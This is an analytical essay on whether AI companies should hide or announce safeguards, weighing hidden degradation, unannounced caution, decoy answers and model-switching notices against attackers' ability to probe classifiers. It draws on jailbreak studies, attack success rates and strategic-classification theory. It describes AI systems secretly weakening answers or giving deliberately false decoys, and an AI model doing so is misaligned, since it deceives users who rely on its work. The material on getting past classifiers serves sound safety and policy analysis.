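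The calculation also omits people the hidden safeguard never affected. Once Anthropic had announced it, anyone building a training pipeline with Fable had reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. With a visible safeguard, a user who sees no notice can put a bad answer down to an ordinary mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by announcing nothing, but if word of the safeguard had then leaked, users would have had reason to doubt answers on every subject.

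AI researchers have a particular reason to dislike this uncertainty. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. If Anthropic sometimes weakened such research on purpose, an outside laboratory that found suspicious errors would also have to rule out Anthropic's interference before it could blame the model.

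Mistakes are also harder to correct when the safeguard is hidden. A researcher who sees a wrong fallback can complain, and each complaint gives the company an example for improving the classifier. People wrongly flagged by a hidden safeguard don't complain, so the company can find its errors only by reviewing flagged conversations itself. A low number of reported false positives would then be weak evidence that the classifier is accurate.

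Secrecy may have worked worst against the companies Anthropic had in mind. A large laboratory can measure whether its training code is as fast as it should be, and it has experts who can recognize a poor design. A graduate student who triggers the same safeguard by accident is less likely to notice. This suggests that the people who stayed fooled would more often have been innocent, though that is an inference, since nobody has published a test of the safeguard.

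Still, an innocent researcher could reasonably have chosen the hidden version before knowing whether either safeguard would catch her. She might prefer a tiny chance of a bad week to a much larger chance of losing an hour. People make a similar trade when they buy cheap nonrefundable flights. But she would need to know the odds and the size of the loss, and Anthropic didn't tell her either of them.

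Anthropic's explanation also depends on its schedule. The company said that a safeguard that is both visible and precise takes time to build. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes that work as repeated tuning to avoid both wrongly flagged and missed requests, while keeping the classifier robust against people trying to get around it. With more time, Anthropic might have had fewer false positives without secrecy. The alternatives in June were to delay the release, launch with a visible safeguard that caught too many people, or leave this one subject unrestricted for a while. The last would have been hard to defend for biological weapons, but it was easier to defend here because Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development were.

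Later experience supports one part of the company's reasoning, that making a safeguard more robust makes it less precise. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new, stronger cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. But Fable's cybersecurity safeguard was visible from the start, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of those false positives secrecy would have prevented.

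### Milder forms of silence

Hidden degradation is only one way of saying nothing. An assistant can also refuse openly without giving its reason, or become more careful without announcing it. The most extreme option is a decoy answer, a deliberately false one that wastes an attacker's time. The arguments for silence support some of these more than others.

| What the assistant does | Does it hinder probing? | Does it allow a narrower safeguard? | Does it avoid an accusation? |
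|---|---|---|---|
| Limits its help openly but gives no reason | Partly: an attacker sees the limit and must guess the cause | Partly | Mostly |
| Becomes more careful without announcing it | Yes, if careful replies are common anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Hides that an answer is weaker | Yes, until the attacker tests it | Yes | Until the user finds out |
| Gives a decoy answer | Yes, and it costs the attacker time | No: each mistake does more harm | Until the user finds out |

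Silence is easiest to defend when the assistant withholds only its reason, because the user still knows that the answer is limited. Under Anthropic's rule for child-safety refusals, Claude states the principle but not the cues that triggered the refusal. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 prompt that describing where the line is would teach people how to rephrase a request to get around it. The rule doesn't require Claude to pretend that it has helped as fully as it can.

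Caution that an assistant doesn't announce is harder to judge. The main example is Anthropic's advice to give shorter replies when a conversation "feels risky or off", which it gave Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and still gave Opus 5 in the November 9 prompt.

Anthropic sets a much lower bar for this advice than for a refusal. The November prompt tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", but a vague feeling that something is wrong is enough for a shorter reply. This probably spares some innocent users a refusal, which is consistent with the argument for narrow safeguards. It also allows Claude to be cautious on very thin evidence.

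The user is unlikely to notice Claude's caution. In the same prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to be brief with everyone, so a short reply is no sign of suspicion and tells attackers and innocent users little. However, Anthropic doesn't tell Claude to conceal its caution, and nothing in that line would stop Claude from answering honestly if someone asked about it.

Whether such a reply misleads anyone depends on what it omits. If the man with the garden asks which border plants are toxic to dogs, Claude could answer his question by naming the common ones in two lines, without adding symptoms, doses or landscaping advice. But if Claude left out half the toxic plants because of his earlier remark and presented the list as complete, that would be hidden degradation. The advice to say less sets no limit on what to leave out, so a model that follows it could easily go from giving brief answers to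 secretly degrading them.

Anthropic's published prompts may also not contain every instruction to be cautious without telling the user. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation. It described detailed rules that aren't in the published prompt, and attributed them to extra blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular features. A model's description of its own instructions is imperfect evidence. But Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Anthropic advises unannounced caution, but they can't rule out that it gives more such advice in unpublished prompts.

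### Decoy answers

Computer security has a long tradition of decoys. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), the astronomer Clifford Stoll describes catching an intruder in the computers of a California laboratory. He filled an account with invented documents about a military network, and the intruder spent so long reading them that the telephone company could trace the call. The trap put almost nobody else at risk, because an honest colleague had no reason to open those files.

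Zhao and colleagues' *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) applies the idea to programs that attack language models automatically and check the replies for signs of success. The defense gives these programs harmless text that looks like a successful result, so they stop searching. In the paper's tests, this cut the attacks' success rate by up to 92 percent. This shows that false feedback can mislead an automated attacker, but it is weaker evidence about a person who tries the answer and finds that it doesn't work.

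Of the arguments for silence, only the one about probing supports decoys, or deliberately false answers, and it supports them strongly. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try again, and one who gets a weak answer may do the same, but one who gets a good decoy believes he has finished. The argument about sparing innocent users counts against decoys. A false answer harms a wrongly suspected user more than an incomplete one does, so a company would need to be much more certain of its suspicion before using a decoy.

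Suppose, for example, that the assistant decides the man with the garden wants to poison the dog, and gives him a decoy list that calls snapdragons deadly and leaves out foxglove. The list protects the dog if he is a poisoner, but if he was venting and has a puppy, he will pull up the harmless snapdragons and perhaps plant foxglove, which is toxic to dogs. An honest refusal would have sent him to a vet or a gardening book.

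Decoy answers can also harm people who never used the assistant. An attacker may pass a false answer on to others, and false instructions for handling chemicals could injure whoever follows them, or a neighbor. Widespread use of decoys would also make true answers less credible. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together needs to believe the reply, and would have less reason to if the assistant were known to lie to anyone it found suspicious.

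OpenAI allows untruthful answers to people clearly acting in bad faith to extract hidden instructions, and this exception avoids most of these dangers. A false statement about a system prompt is unlikely to hurt anyone who believes it. Harmless text sent to a program plainly running an automated attack is also unlikely to hurt anyone. A decoy about plants, medicines or code is much harder to justify, because an innocent person may act on it.

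## The case for announcing the restriction but not its trigger

A company can also tell the user that it has limited the assistant's help, and what to do next, without saying which words or signals caused the limit. The security engineer would learn that her review of the password-reset code is incomplete and that somebody else should check it, but not that her earlier question about taking over accounts had made the assistant suspicious.

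The argument for this position is that innocent users and attackers need different facts. Hidden degradation deceives the engineer about her code, and a notice that the review is incomplete corrects her belief with or without a reason. An attacker gains more from the reason. Suppose one of twelve phrases in his message triggered a classifier. If the notice includes that phrase, he can drop it and keep the rest. Otherwise he has to find it by sending altered versions, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice him. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on a programming model, describes tracking each account's total risk over time, with strikes and expert review, so he could lose his account after repeated attempts.

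The company gives up little by admitting the limit itself, since an attacker can usually recognize a refusal.

In the system card, OpenAI similarly describes the kinds of cybersecurity request it considers risky and the measures it takes against them, but it keeps details "potentially useful to attackers" in an internal report.

### The blue hedgehog

Willison reproduces an example refusal from Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that follows this principle. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. Claude replies that it can't draw him because this is Sonic, the video game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Anthropic says Claude should decline in one sentence "without explaining what made it recognizable".

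This copyright rule applies to everyone, so Claude isn't expressing suspicion of the parent. But Claude probably leaves out the telltale features for the same reason. If Claude said it had recognized Sonic by his color and speed, someone who still wanted him could ask for a slow green hedgehog and change the color later. Anthropic also guards against this directly by telling Claude that it should judge what the finished picture would show and that a new color or pose doesn't make a character original.

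Leaving out the features hides almost nothing here, because the parent mentioned only three of them and Claude named the character. The omission also barely affects the parent, who knows what Claude won't draw, has another banner to use, and would gain little from an analysis of the hedgehog's features.

### What users of Claude and Codex see

Anthropic's apps come close to this middle position. When an Opus model replaces Fable after a block, the user sees a notice of the change, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The Opus model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, which makes this a defensive state, but the user can switch back at any time. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send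 it to the other model.

Anthropic publishes the subjects that cause a fallback: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. The fallback for language model development replaced the hidden safeguard of June 2026 and still applies to Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic shortened the description in its November prompt. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the notice identifies the passage that triggered the classifier. Users get general advice that editing the previous message often helps, and a feedback button for reporting mistakes.

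A model label works well as a notice because the substitute model is free to do its best. If the engineer sees from the label that Opus 4.8 reviewed her code, she knows that a weaker model has read all of it and can decide how far to trust the result. If Fable had reviewed the code but held something back, a label with its name wouldn't help her, because she would need to know which part was missing.

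OpenAI has used a different procedure for cybersecurity and biology requests to certain GPT-5.6 models in the API and in Codex, its programming agent. The Codex user first sees the message "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." An automated check runs, and then either the reply continues or the user sees "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this procedure won't switch models silently. An innocent user who passes the check therefore gets a delayed answer from the model she chose, whereas on Claude she gets an answer from a weaker model.

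OpenAI adds that seeing such a message does not by itself mean it has decided the user broke its rules. This is accurate, since an automated score is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, and it should make the message less insulting. But OpenAI put this reassurance in a help article, so a user who reads only the message will miss it.

The message can also point the user to the wrong cause. A check may start because of the current request or reply, or because the account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky. In the second case, OpenAI may check everything the account sends to the affected models, whatever the subject. The engineer might ask for help with a spreadsheet and read that "this request" needs a safety check, when the cause is the work she did yesterday. "Recent activity on your account has led to extra checks" would be more accurate and still wouldn't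 tell an attacker which activity triggered them.

OpenAI used to show some users the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", and others the same sentence about biological safety. These users learned the category of concern and that it had built up over time. The newer message is gentler, but it gives less information to innocent users as well as to attackers.

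### How OpenAI came to announce its switches

OpenAI adopted these notices after users had twice caught it changing models without telling them. In the first case, which began as a test in September 2025, it rerouted sensitive or emotional messages away from the model the user had chosen, often GPT-4o. OpenAI was concerned about distress rather than crime, but users still got a more cautious model because of what they had written. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The switch applied to one message at a time and, as The Decoder reported, was obvious only to people who asked.

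Turley was responding to complaints. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The article also reports that users could not turn the switching off. A notice would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but people who wanted to keep the model they paid for would still have been unhappy.

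By October 2025, an OpenAI help article explained why a reply might carry the label "Used GPT-5". A user quotes from it in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum. The article gives sensitive topics, such as signs of acute distress, as a reason for switching models, but doesn't specify which words trigger the switch. Someone who replied didn't believe this explanation, suspected OpenAI of saving money, and complained that the switch was hard to see in the mobile app. In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported that the label appeared while the menu still showed GPT-4o, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or mislabeled the reply.

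OpenAI made much the same mistake again in February 2026, this time with a safeguard against misuse. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), said that requests with elevated cybersecurity risk "may be automatically routed" to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but it did not tell users when their own requests were rerouted.

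A week later, in a thread called *Ask HN* (2026) on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. It happened again later, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

Keeping quiet about the switch achieved little here, because anyone willing to read a log could discover it. An attacker testing the safeguard has a strong reason to check the log, while an engineer busy with her own code may just think the model is performing poorly.

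In a thread on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a poster quoted a message, apparently from the company, describing a plan to notify rerouted users throughout Codex and link them to its program for approved security users. The poster accused OpenAI of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". The later message about additional safety checks goes further than the plan by letting the user decide whether to change models.

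### When another company builds the product

Many people use these models through products that other companies build on the API. Suppose the engineer uses a code-review tool from a small software firm. When a safeguard intervenes, the firm receives the information, but the engineer may not.

Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation that comes with a refusal and not to build software that depends on its wording, but this technical advice doesn't oblige them to inform anyone. Anthropic sometimes leaves both the category and the explanation empty because the refusal fits none of its named categories. The developer then can't give the user a reason. A careless developer may not notice the refusals, since they arrive as successful responses and aren't counted as errors.

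The API switches models only if the developer sets this up. If the firm does, the first substituted reply contains a marker where the second model took over. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute, to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Those replies carry no marker, because no model declined on that turn. If the firm shows a notice only when it receives a marker, the engineer will see one notice and then up to an hour of unlabelled answers from the weaker model. Each response still includes the model's name, but the firm has to check for it.

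The wording also matters if the firm passes it on unedited. In Anthropic's sample, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". A sample from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Claude, refers to "violative cyber content". A classifier flagged the engineer's request in both cases, but from the AWS wording she would conclude that she had broken a rule.

Restrictions on whole organizations are a harder problem for OpenAI. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its strongest cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes certain unpublished thresholds. The developer's program then receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the organization gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may cut off the whole organization.

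In that case the engineer loses access because of a stranger's requests, so it would be false to tell her that her own conduct was the cause. The firm could truthfully tell her that a safety restriction on its account has made the service unavailable. Even when OpenAI restricts only her, it may know her just by an identifier, so probably only the firm can reach her. OpenAI can promise to notify its own users, but it would have to require developers to pass the notice on to theirs.

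### Can anyone contest a vague notice?

The first objection is that people can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, saved memories and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Suppose the engineer attaches a log of a past attack on her company and asks a harmless question about it, and Claude switches models. She follows Anthropic's advice, rewords her question and tries Fable again, but Claude switches again because the log is still there. If she knew that the log was the problem, she could remove it in a few seconds.

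Her account may also matter. Anthropic writes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks. Two colleagues could then send the same request and get different results, and neither could find the cause in the text.

A label without a reason leaves even more doubt. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user describes choosing one model and seeing another named on every reply for eight days. The user exported their data, which confirmed the substitution but didn't show its cause, and asked other users whether it was a fault or an experiment. Support had promised to pass the case to specialists, but four days later the user had heard nothing. The cause may have had nothing to do with suspicion, but someone in this position doesn't know whether to report a bug or appeal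 a restriction.

Defenders of the middle position can reply that a user may not need to know the trigger to make a complaint, as long as the person reviewing it does. A student can ask for an exam to be marked again without knowing which answer lost the points. OpenAI asks users whose legitimate requests it repeatedly blocks to send the exact message they saw, the model, the time, the request ID if they have it, and a short description of the task. With that ID, a reviewer could presumably find the flagged request and compare it with the engineer's explanation. This works only if someone with the authority to lift the restriction reads what she sends.

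A company could also tell the user where the trigger was without revealing what it was. "Something in an attached file" would have solved the engineer's problem with the log, and "an earlier message" or "recent activity on your account" would help in other cases. An attacker would learn where to look but would still have to find the passage. None of the notices that Anthropic and OpenAI describe consistently separates the trigger's source from its content, though OpenAI's older wording about flagged conversations came close.

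### When the category reveals the trigger

The opposite objection is that naming a category in the notice may already reveal too much. If someone sends one short question about a virus and the notice mentions biology, the trigger is obvious.

Users can sometimes work out which category of request triggered the restriction even when nobody tells them. Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests from Fable to Opus 4.8, but sends biology and AI development requests to Opus 5. Attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning get no substitute model. Anyone who has read the help article can therefore infer from an Opus 4.8 label that the cybersecurity classifier fired.

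Naming the category of a restriction gives attackers little new information, because they know what they asked for. A man who wants to break into accounts will not be surprised that a cybersecurity safeguard stopped him. The category is often more informative to an innocent user whose request the classifier misunderstood. If she asked about a computer virus and the notice gives biology as the category, she can see the mistake at once and report it.

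The trigger reveals much more than the category when a message is long, or when suspicion has built up over several messages. An attacker in the engineer's place couldn't tell from the word "cybersecurity" whether the company had reacted to the request to find every flaw, the earlier question about reset links, or both. Withholding the trigger therefore protects the safeguard best when suspicion depends on the user's history, but an innocent user also has the most trouble guessing the trigger in those cases.

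Companies have other ways to slow down probing. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this for biology, AI development and attempts to extract reasoning, where it measures the fewest false positives, but not for cybersecurity. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive even if the attacker knows what set off the classifier. However, innocent users in those categories pay for some requests that the company refuses by mistake.

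### Three notices for the engineer

The assistant could have added any of these notices to the engineer's review, which left out the flaw that keeps old reset links working:

1. "This review is incomplete. Please have the code checked elsewhere before you use it."
2. "A cybersecurity safeguard limited this review. It does not fully cover password-reset links, so please have that part checked elsewhere. You can report a mistake here."
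3. "I limited the review of password-reset links because you asked earlier how an attacker could use one to take over an account. If you were writing a test, you can explain that here."

| Notice | What an innocent engineer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to rely on the review, but not where the gap is | Something is missing |
| 2 | Which part to check, and where to complain | The subject of the safeguard, which he could probably guess |
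| 3 | Also why the assistant limited its help, and what to explain | Also which earlier question to leave out next time |

The second notice protects her customers much better than the first. If a colleague needs two days to check all the code but only two hours to check the reset links, she is far more likely to arrange the shorter check. The third notice lets her defend herself against the suspicion, but it gives her customers no further protection, since she already knows which part to check.

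An attacker gains the most when the notice identifies the question that made the assistant suspicious. He can then start a new conversation without that question, and unless the company is also watching his account, the assistant may have no reason to limit its help.

The second notice has a less obvious risk. The code might belong to someone else whose system he plans to attack. If the assistant mentions reset links only when it has found a flaw in them, he can tell from the notice that the flaw exists. To avoid this, the assistant would have to use the same words whenever it limits such a review, whether or not it has found anything. "Does not fully cover" would be true either way, provided the assistant leaves each of these reviews incomplete.

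The third notice also prompts the user to give an explanation that the assistant may be unable to check. If the assistant gives the engineer the full review as soon as she says she was writing a test, an attacker can get a full review by saying the same thing. She could show the assistant her test, but an attacker could write one too.

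## How much a notice helps an attacker

An attacker can often tell from a reply alone that a safeguard has limited it. A refusal makes this obvious, and a security review that misses an easy flaw strongly suggests it. A notice helps him only if he learns something from it that he couldn't infer from the reply, so the same notice can help him more in some cases than in others.

### Measuring what the notice adds

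Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If someone thinks an event has probability p, his uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An attacker's uncertainty about whether the assistant suspects him can be measured in bits. It is 1 bit at even odds, as with a coin toss he hasn't seen, and 0 bits when he is sure either way. The value of a notice to him is his uncertainty after reading the reply alone, minus his uncertainty after reading the notice as well.

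Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has flagged his request, and that the notice appears if and only if a flag has limited the reply. Reading the notice makes him certain that his request was flagged, so it gives him as many bits of information as he still lacked after reading the reply.

| The reply | How often he can tell whether a flag limited it | The most a notice can add |
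|---|---|---|
| An open refusal | Always | 0 bits |
| A weaker answer that is easy to recognize | 90 percent of the time | 0.47 bits |
| A weaker answer that is hard to recognize | 70 percent of the time | 0.88 bits |
| A weaker answer that looks the same as a full one | 50 percent of the time, by guessing | 1 bit |

In the second row, −0.9 log₂ 0.9 is about 0.14 and −0.1 log₂ 0.1 is about 0.33, for a total of 0.47. The figures are upper limits because the attacker learns less from a notice that sometimes fails to appear or appears by mistake. He also has the most to learn when he starts from even odds. If he puts the chance of a flag at 95 percent, as someone openly asking for malware might, he has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty before he sees any reply.

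The security engineer learns the same thing from the notice as an attacker does. When a weakened review looks just like a full one, the notice gives the attacker one bit of information, but without it the engineer can't tell that her review is incomplete. Silence therefore works best against attackers when it misleads innocent users most. Attackers also have more reason than innocent users to test what they get.

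Getting around a safeguard can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for two attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 percent right, but it got 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. An attacker who receives a poor answer may therefore be unable to tell whether a hidden safeguard or his own attack weakened it.

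The calculation so far covers only whether a flag exists. The attacker's bigger problem is finding what triggered it. In the earlier example with twelve possible phrases, if he has no idea which one set off the classifier, his uncertainty is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A notice that quotes the phrase removes all of it. A notice that reports only the limit gives him at most one bit per attempt, so he needs at least four attempts. If the assistant silently weakens its answers and he can recognize this 90 percent of the time, each attempt gives him at most 0.53 bits, so he needs at least seven.

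With these numbers, withholding the trigger raises the attacker's minimum number of attempts from one to four, and hiding the limit as well raises it to seven. Both increases are larger when suspicion has built up over several messages. But an attacker with a program that sends requests automatically can easily make seven attempts.

The number of bits a notice reveals also doesn't measure the harm it does. Learning that a flag exists helps an attacker only if they can act on it, for example by asking another way or switching to another assistant.

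### Several messages and several tries

Tests of multi-turn jailbreaks show high success rates against models that companies have since replaced. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks succeeded on the first try 71 percent of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 62 percent of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An added defense cut the rate for GPT-4.1-mini to 19 percent. Two defenses cut the rate for Llama to 18 and 24 percent.

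*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested one multi-turn attack and three single-message attacks on four sets of harmful requests. The multi-turn attack succeeded 77 to 98 percent of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 37 to 54 percent against the newer GPT-5-mini. The strongest single-message attack succeeded 16 to 38 percent of the time against GPT-5-mini, and the weakest never exceeded 2 percent.

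These figures probably overstate the attackers' success, because Zhao and colleagues counted every success the attack programs reported, and such programs make many mistakes. In a later study, *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) checked the results of one program that had attacked an old open model. Of the 23 successes the program reported, 10 were real.

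It is also unclear how much the extra messages contribute. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it gets a larger search budget. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with five conversations per model, attacks succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once against Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in the first round. The third model firmly refused in the first round of one conversation but gave way after the attacker changed approach. That was the only case in which an attacker clearly adapted to a refusal, so the test gives little evidence about how much a warning would have helped.

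Zhao and colleagues offer more direct evidence that refusals are useful to attackers. They used a program to attack a filter that blocks harmful requests. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12 percent did so on the first attempt, 26 percent by the second, 36 percent by the third, 80 percent by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The researchers conclude that the program used early refusals to improve its later requests.

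The final 100 percent means little, because the count leaves out attacks that never succeeded. The jump at the fourth attempt is more informative. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the number of first successes would fall at each step, because fewer attacks would remain. Instead, 44 percent of the successful attacks first succeeded at the fourth attempt, against 10 percent at the third. The program's attempts improved, and the refusals may have been the cause, but it might also have reached a better approach without them. A fair test would run the same program without feedback.

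### When feedback is worth hiding

Repeated attempts can succeed even if the attacker learns nothing from his failures. In the mathematical model of Soosahabi and Namsani, a defense misses a share b of harmful replies, and the attacker's program recognizes a share r of those that get through. If every attempt has the same chance, the probability of at least one recognized success in N attempts is

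1 − (1 − br)ᴺ

If a defense misses 5 percent of attacks and the attacker's program recognizes 90 percent of the successes, the chance of finding at least one success is 37 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The formula does not account for learning between attempts. Refusals help the attacker here only because a program can easily recognize and discard them. If one attempt in a hundred got through, hiding the flags would not stop it but would make it harder to find among the failures.

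Soosahabi and Namsani tested how much refusals help an attacker by replacing them with harmless decoys. They ran three attack programs with 50 harmful goals each against two weakly protected open models, with a separate filter checking the replies. Between 6 and 20 percent of the attacks succeeded when the filter produced refusals, but at most 2 percent did when it produced decoys, mostly because the programs accepted a decoy and stopped.

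An attacker who expects decoys does better. One program, adjusted to distrust cooperative-looking replies, succeeded with 2 of the 50 goals against decoys and 5 against refusals, though that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also calculated that checking replies by hand would help the attacker. With a defense that misses 5 percent of harmful replies and a fairly lenient automatic judge, decoys keep his success rate below 7 percent if he can check one reply per round, and below 29 percent if he can check five. With the strictest judge they considered, those limits rise to 35 and 88 percent.

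The experiment compares decoys with refusals, so it doesn't test the effect of attaching a notice to a refusal. The program has already recognized the refusal, so the notice adds nothing about whether a flag exists, but it may still show which safeguard was responsible. According to Anthropic's guide to the first version of Fable's fallback, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself return the same refusal code, and the accompanying category identifies the classifier. That category could help an attacker decide whether he has to get past the classifier or the model.

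Confusing an attacker also works only when he can't easily check his results. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where he can verify every attempt directly, such as when he is trying to obtain a key that either works or doesn't. Someone attacking a password-reset system can often try a suspected flaw on the system itself, so hiding that a review was weakened does little to protect the company. Someone given wrong instructions for a biological experiment might need a laboratory and several weeks to discover the error. The case for hiding a flag is therefore stronger in biology than in much of cybersecurity, although a false or weakened answer can also do more harm to an innocent biologist, because he too would be slow to discover the error.

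The researchers did not study how decoys affect innocent people. They accept that innocent users may sometimes need a clear refusal as a warning or explanation.

### How strong the classifier is

Better detection can matter far more than a few extra bits of secrecy. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack several versions of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers looked for one method that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

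Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000, to an older system that checked requests and replies separately. They found two in 226,000, or one in 113,000, when a classifier read each reply together with the request. A two-stage version that used less compute had about the same rate. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, no tester found a method that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers.

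These attackers had a financial reason to get past the safeguard and knew it existed, so Anthropic was not relying on keeping its existence secret. The final system flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier one. A company can therefore sometimes make a safeguard harder to defeat while interrupting fewer users, which weakens the argument that it must choose between hiding the safeguard and flagging more innocent people.

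Expert testers outside the paid program found methods that worked across all the questions against the two-stage version of the classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The average of 113,000 queries is very uncertain because it comes from only two vulnerabilities.

Similarly, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. It blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupted routine coding more often.

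None of these studies tested attackers with both a visible flag and a hidden one. The bits measure how much information a notice could give attackers, but its effect on their success is still a guess.

### What happens when people adapt to the rule

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change how they look to a classifier to get a better result. In the standard example, a bank favors applicants who have several credit cards, so some applicants open cards they don't need, and the number of cards stops predicting who repays. An important early paper, *Strategic Classification* by Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016), models this as a game in which the bank announces a rule, having considered how applicants will respond, and applicants then spend money or effort to adapt to it.

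Suppose only applicants with a true score of 600 or more repay their loans, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 50 points. The bank announces that it requires 650. Everyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach 650 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps its requirement secret and applicants think it is 640, which is only ten points too low. Those with true scores from 600 to 639 raise them to 640, and those from 640 to 649 leave them alone. The bank rejects everyone in this 50-point range, although they would have repaid.

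*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting loss the price of opacity. It is the classifier's error rate when people must guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. The price can be negative, because people's bad guesses sometimes cancel out the classifier's mistakes. But it must be positive if secrecy changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the classifier would misclassify if the rule were known.

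This condition follows from arithmetic. Suppose the known rule is wrong about 5 percent of people, and secrecy changes the decision for 12 percent. At most 5 of those 12 points can correct existing mistakes. At least 7 must be new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

Ghalme and colleagues also used about 20,000 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret rule. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other decisions, and still raised it by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site were worse off because they had less to learn from.

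Secrecy can also do damage when the rule keeps changing, because people who can't see the current rule may respond to past ones, like students who prepare for last year's admission standard. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) prove in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that this can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes in the worst case. In some cases the multiplier is the number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. In others it is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people remember old rules for longer. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker could make ten times as many mistakes.

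AI companies change their classifiers often. Anthropic retrained Fable's cybersecurity classifier in June and updated its biology classifier in August. An engineer who learned in May how to describe her work so that the old classifier accepted it might be following outdated advice in July. She would then be in the same position as the honest applicant who would have met the requirement if she had known it.

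Still, these results give only limited support for openness about AI safeguards. The bank in the example chose 650 because it expected people to inflate their scores. If a company designs a classifier assuming nobody will adapt to it, publishing the rule could make the classifier much less accurate. The studies also count every mistake equally. A bank might accept one bad loan to avoid rejecting one good customer, but a company might reasonably block thousands of innocent questions about viruses to stop one person from making a weapon. Secrecy could increase the total number of mistakes and still be worth it if it prevented the most dangerous ones.

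### Should a safeguard survive being known?

Security engineers have long distrusted defenses that depend on secrecy. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, which its users can easily change, needs to stay secret. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's results.

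This principle counts against a safeguard that works only while nobody knows it exists. It doesn't require a company to reveal every trigger. But a classifier has no separate key that the company can replace after a leak. An attacker wants to know which requests get through, and that depends on everything the classifier learned in training. If he finds a gap, the company may have to retrain the classifier, which risks more false positives.

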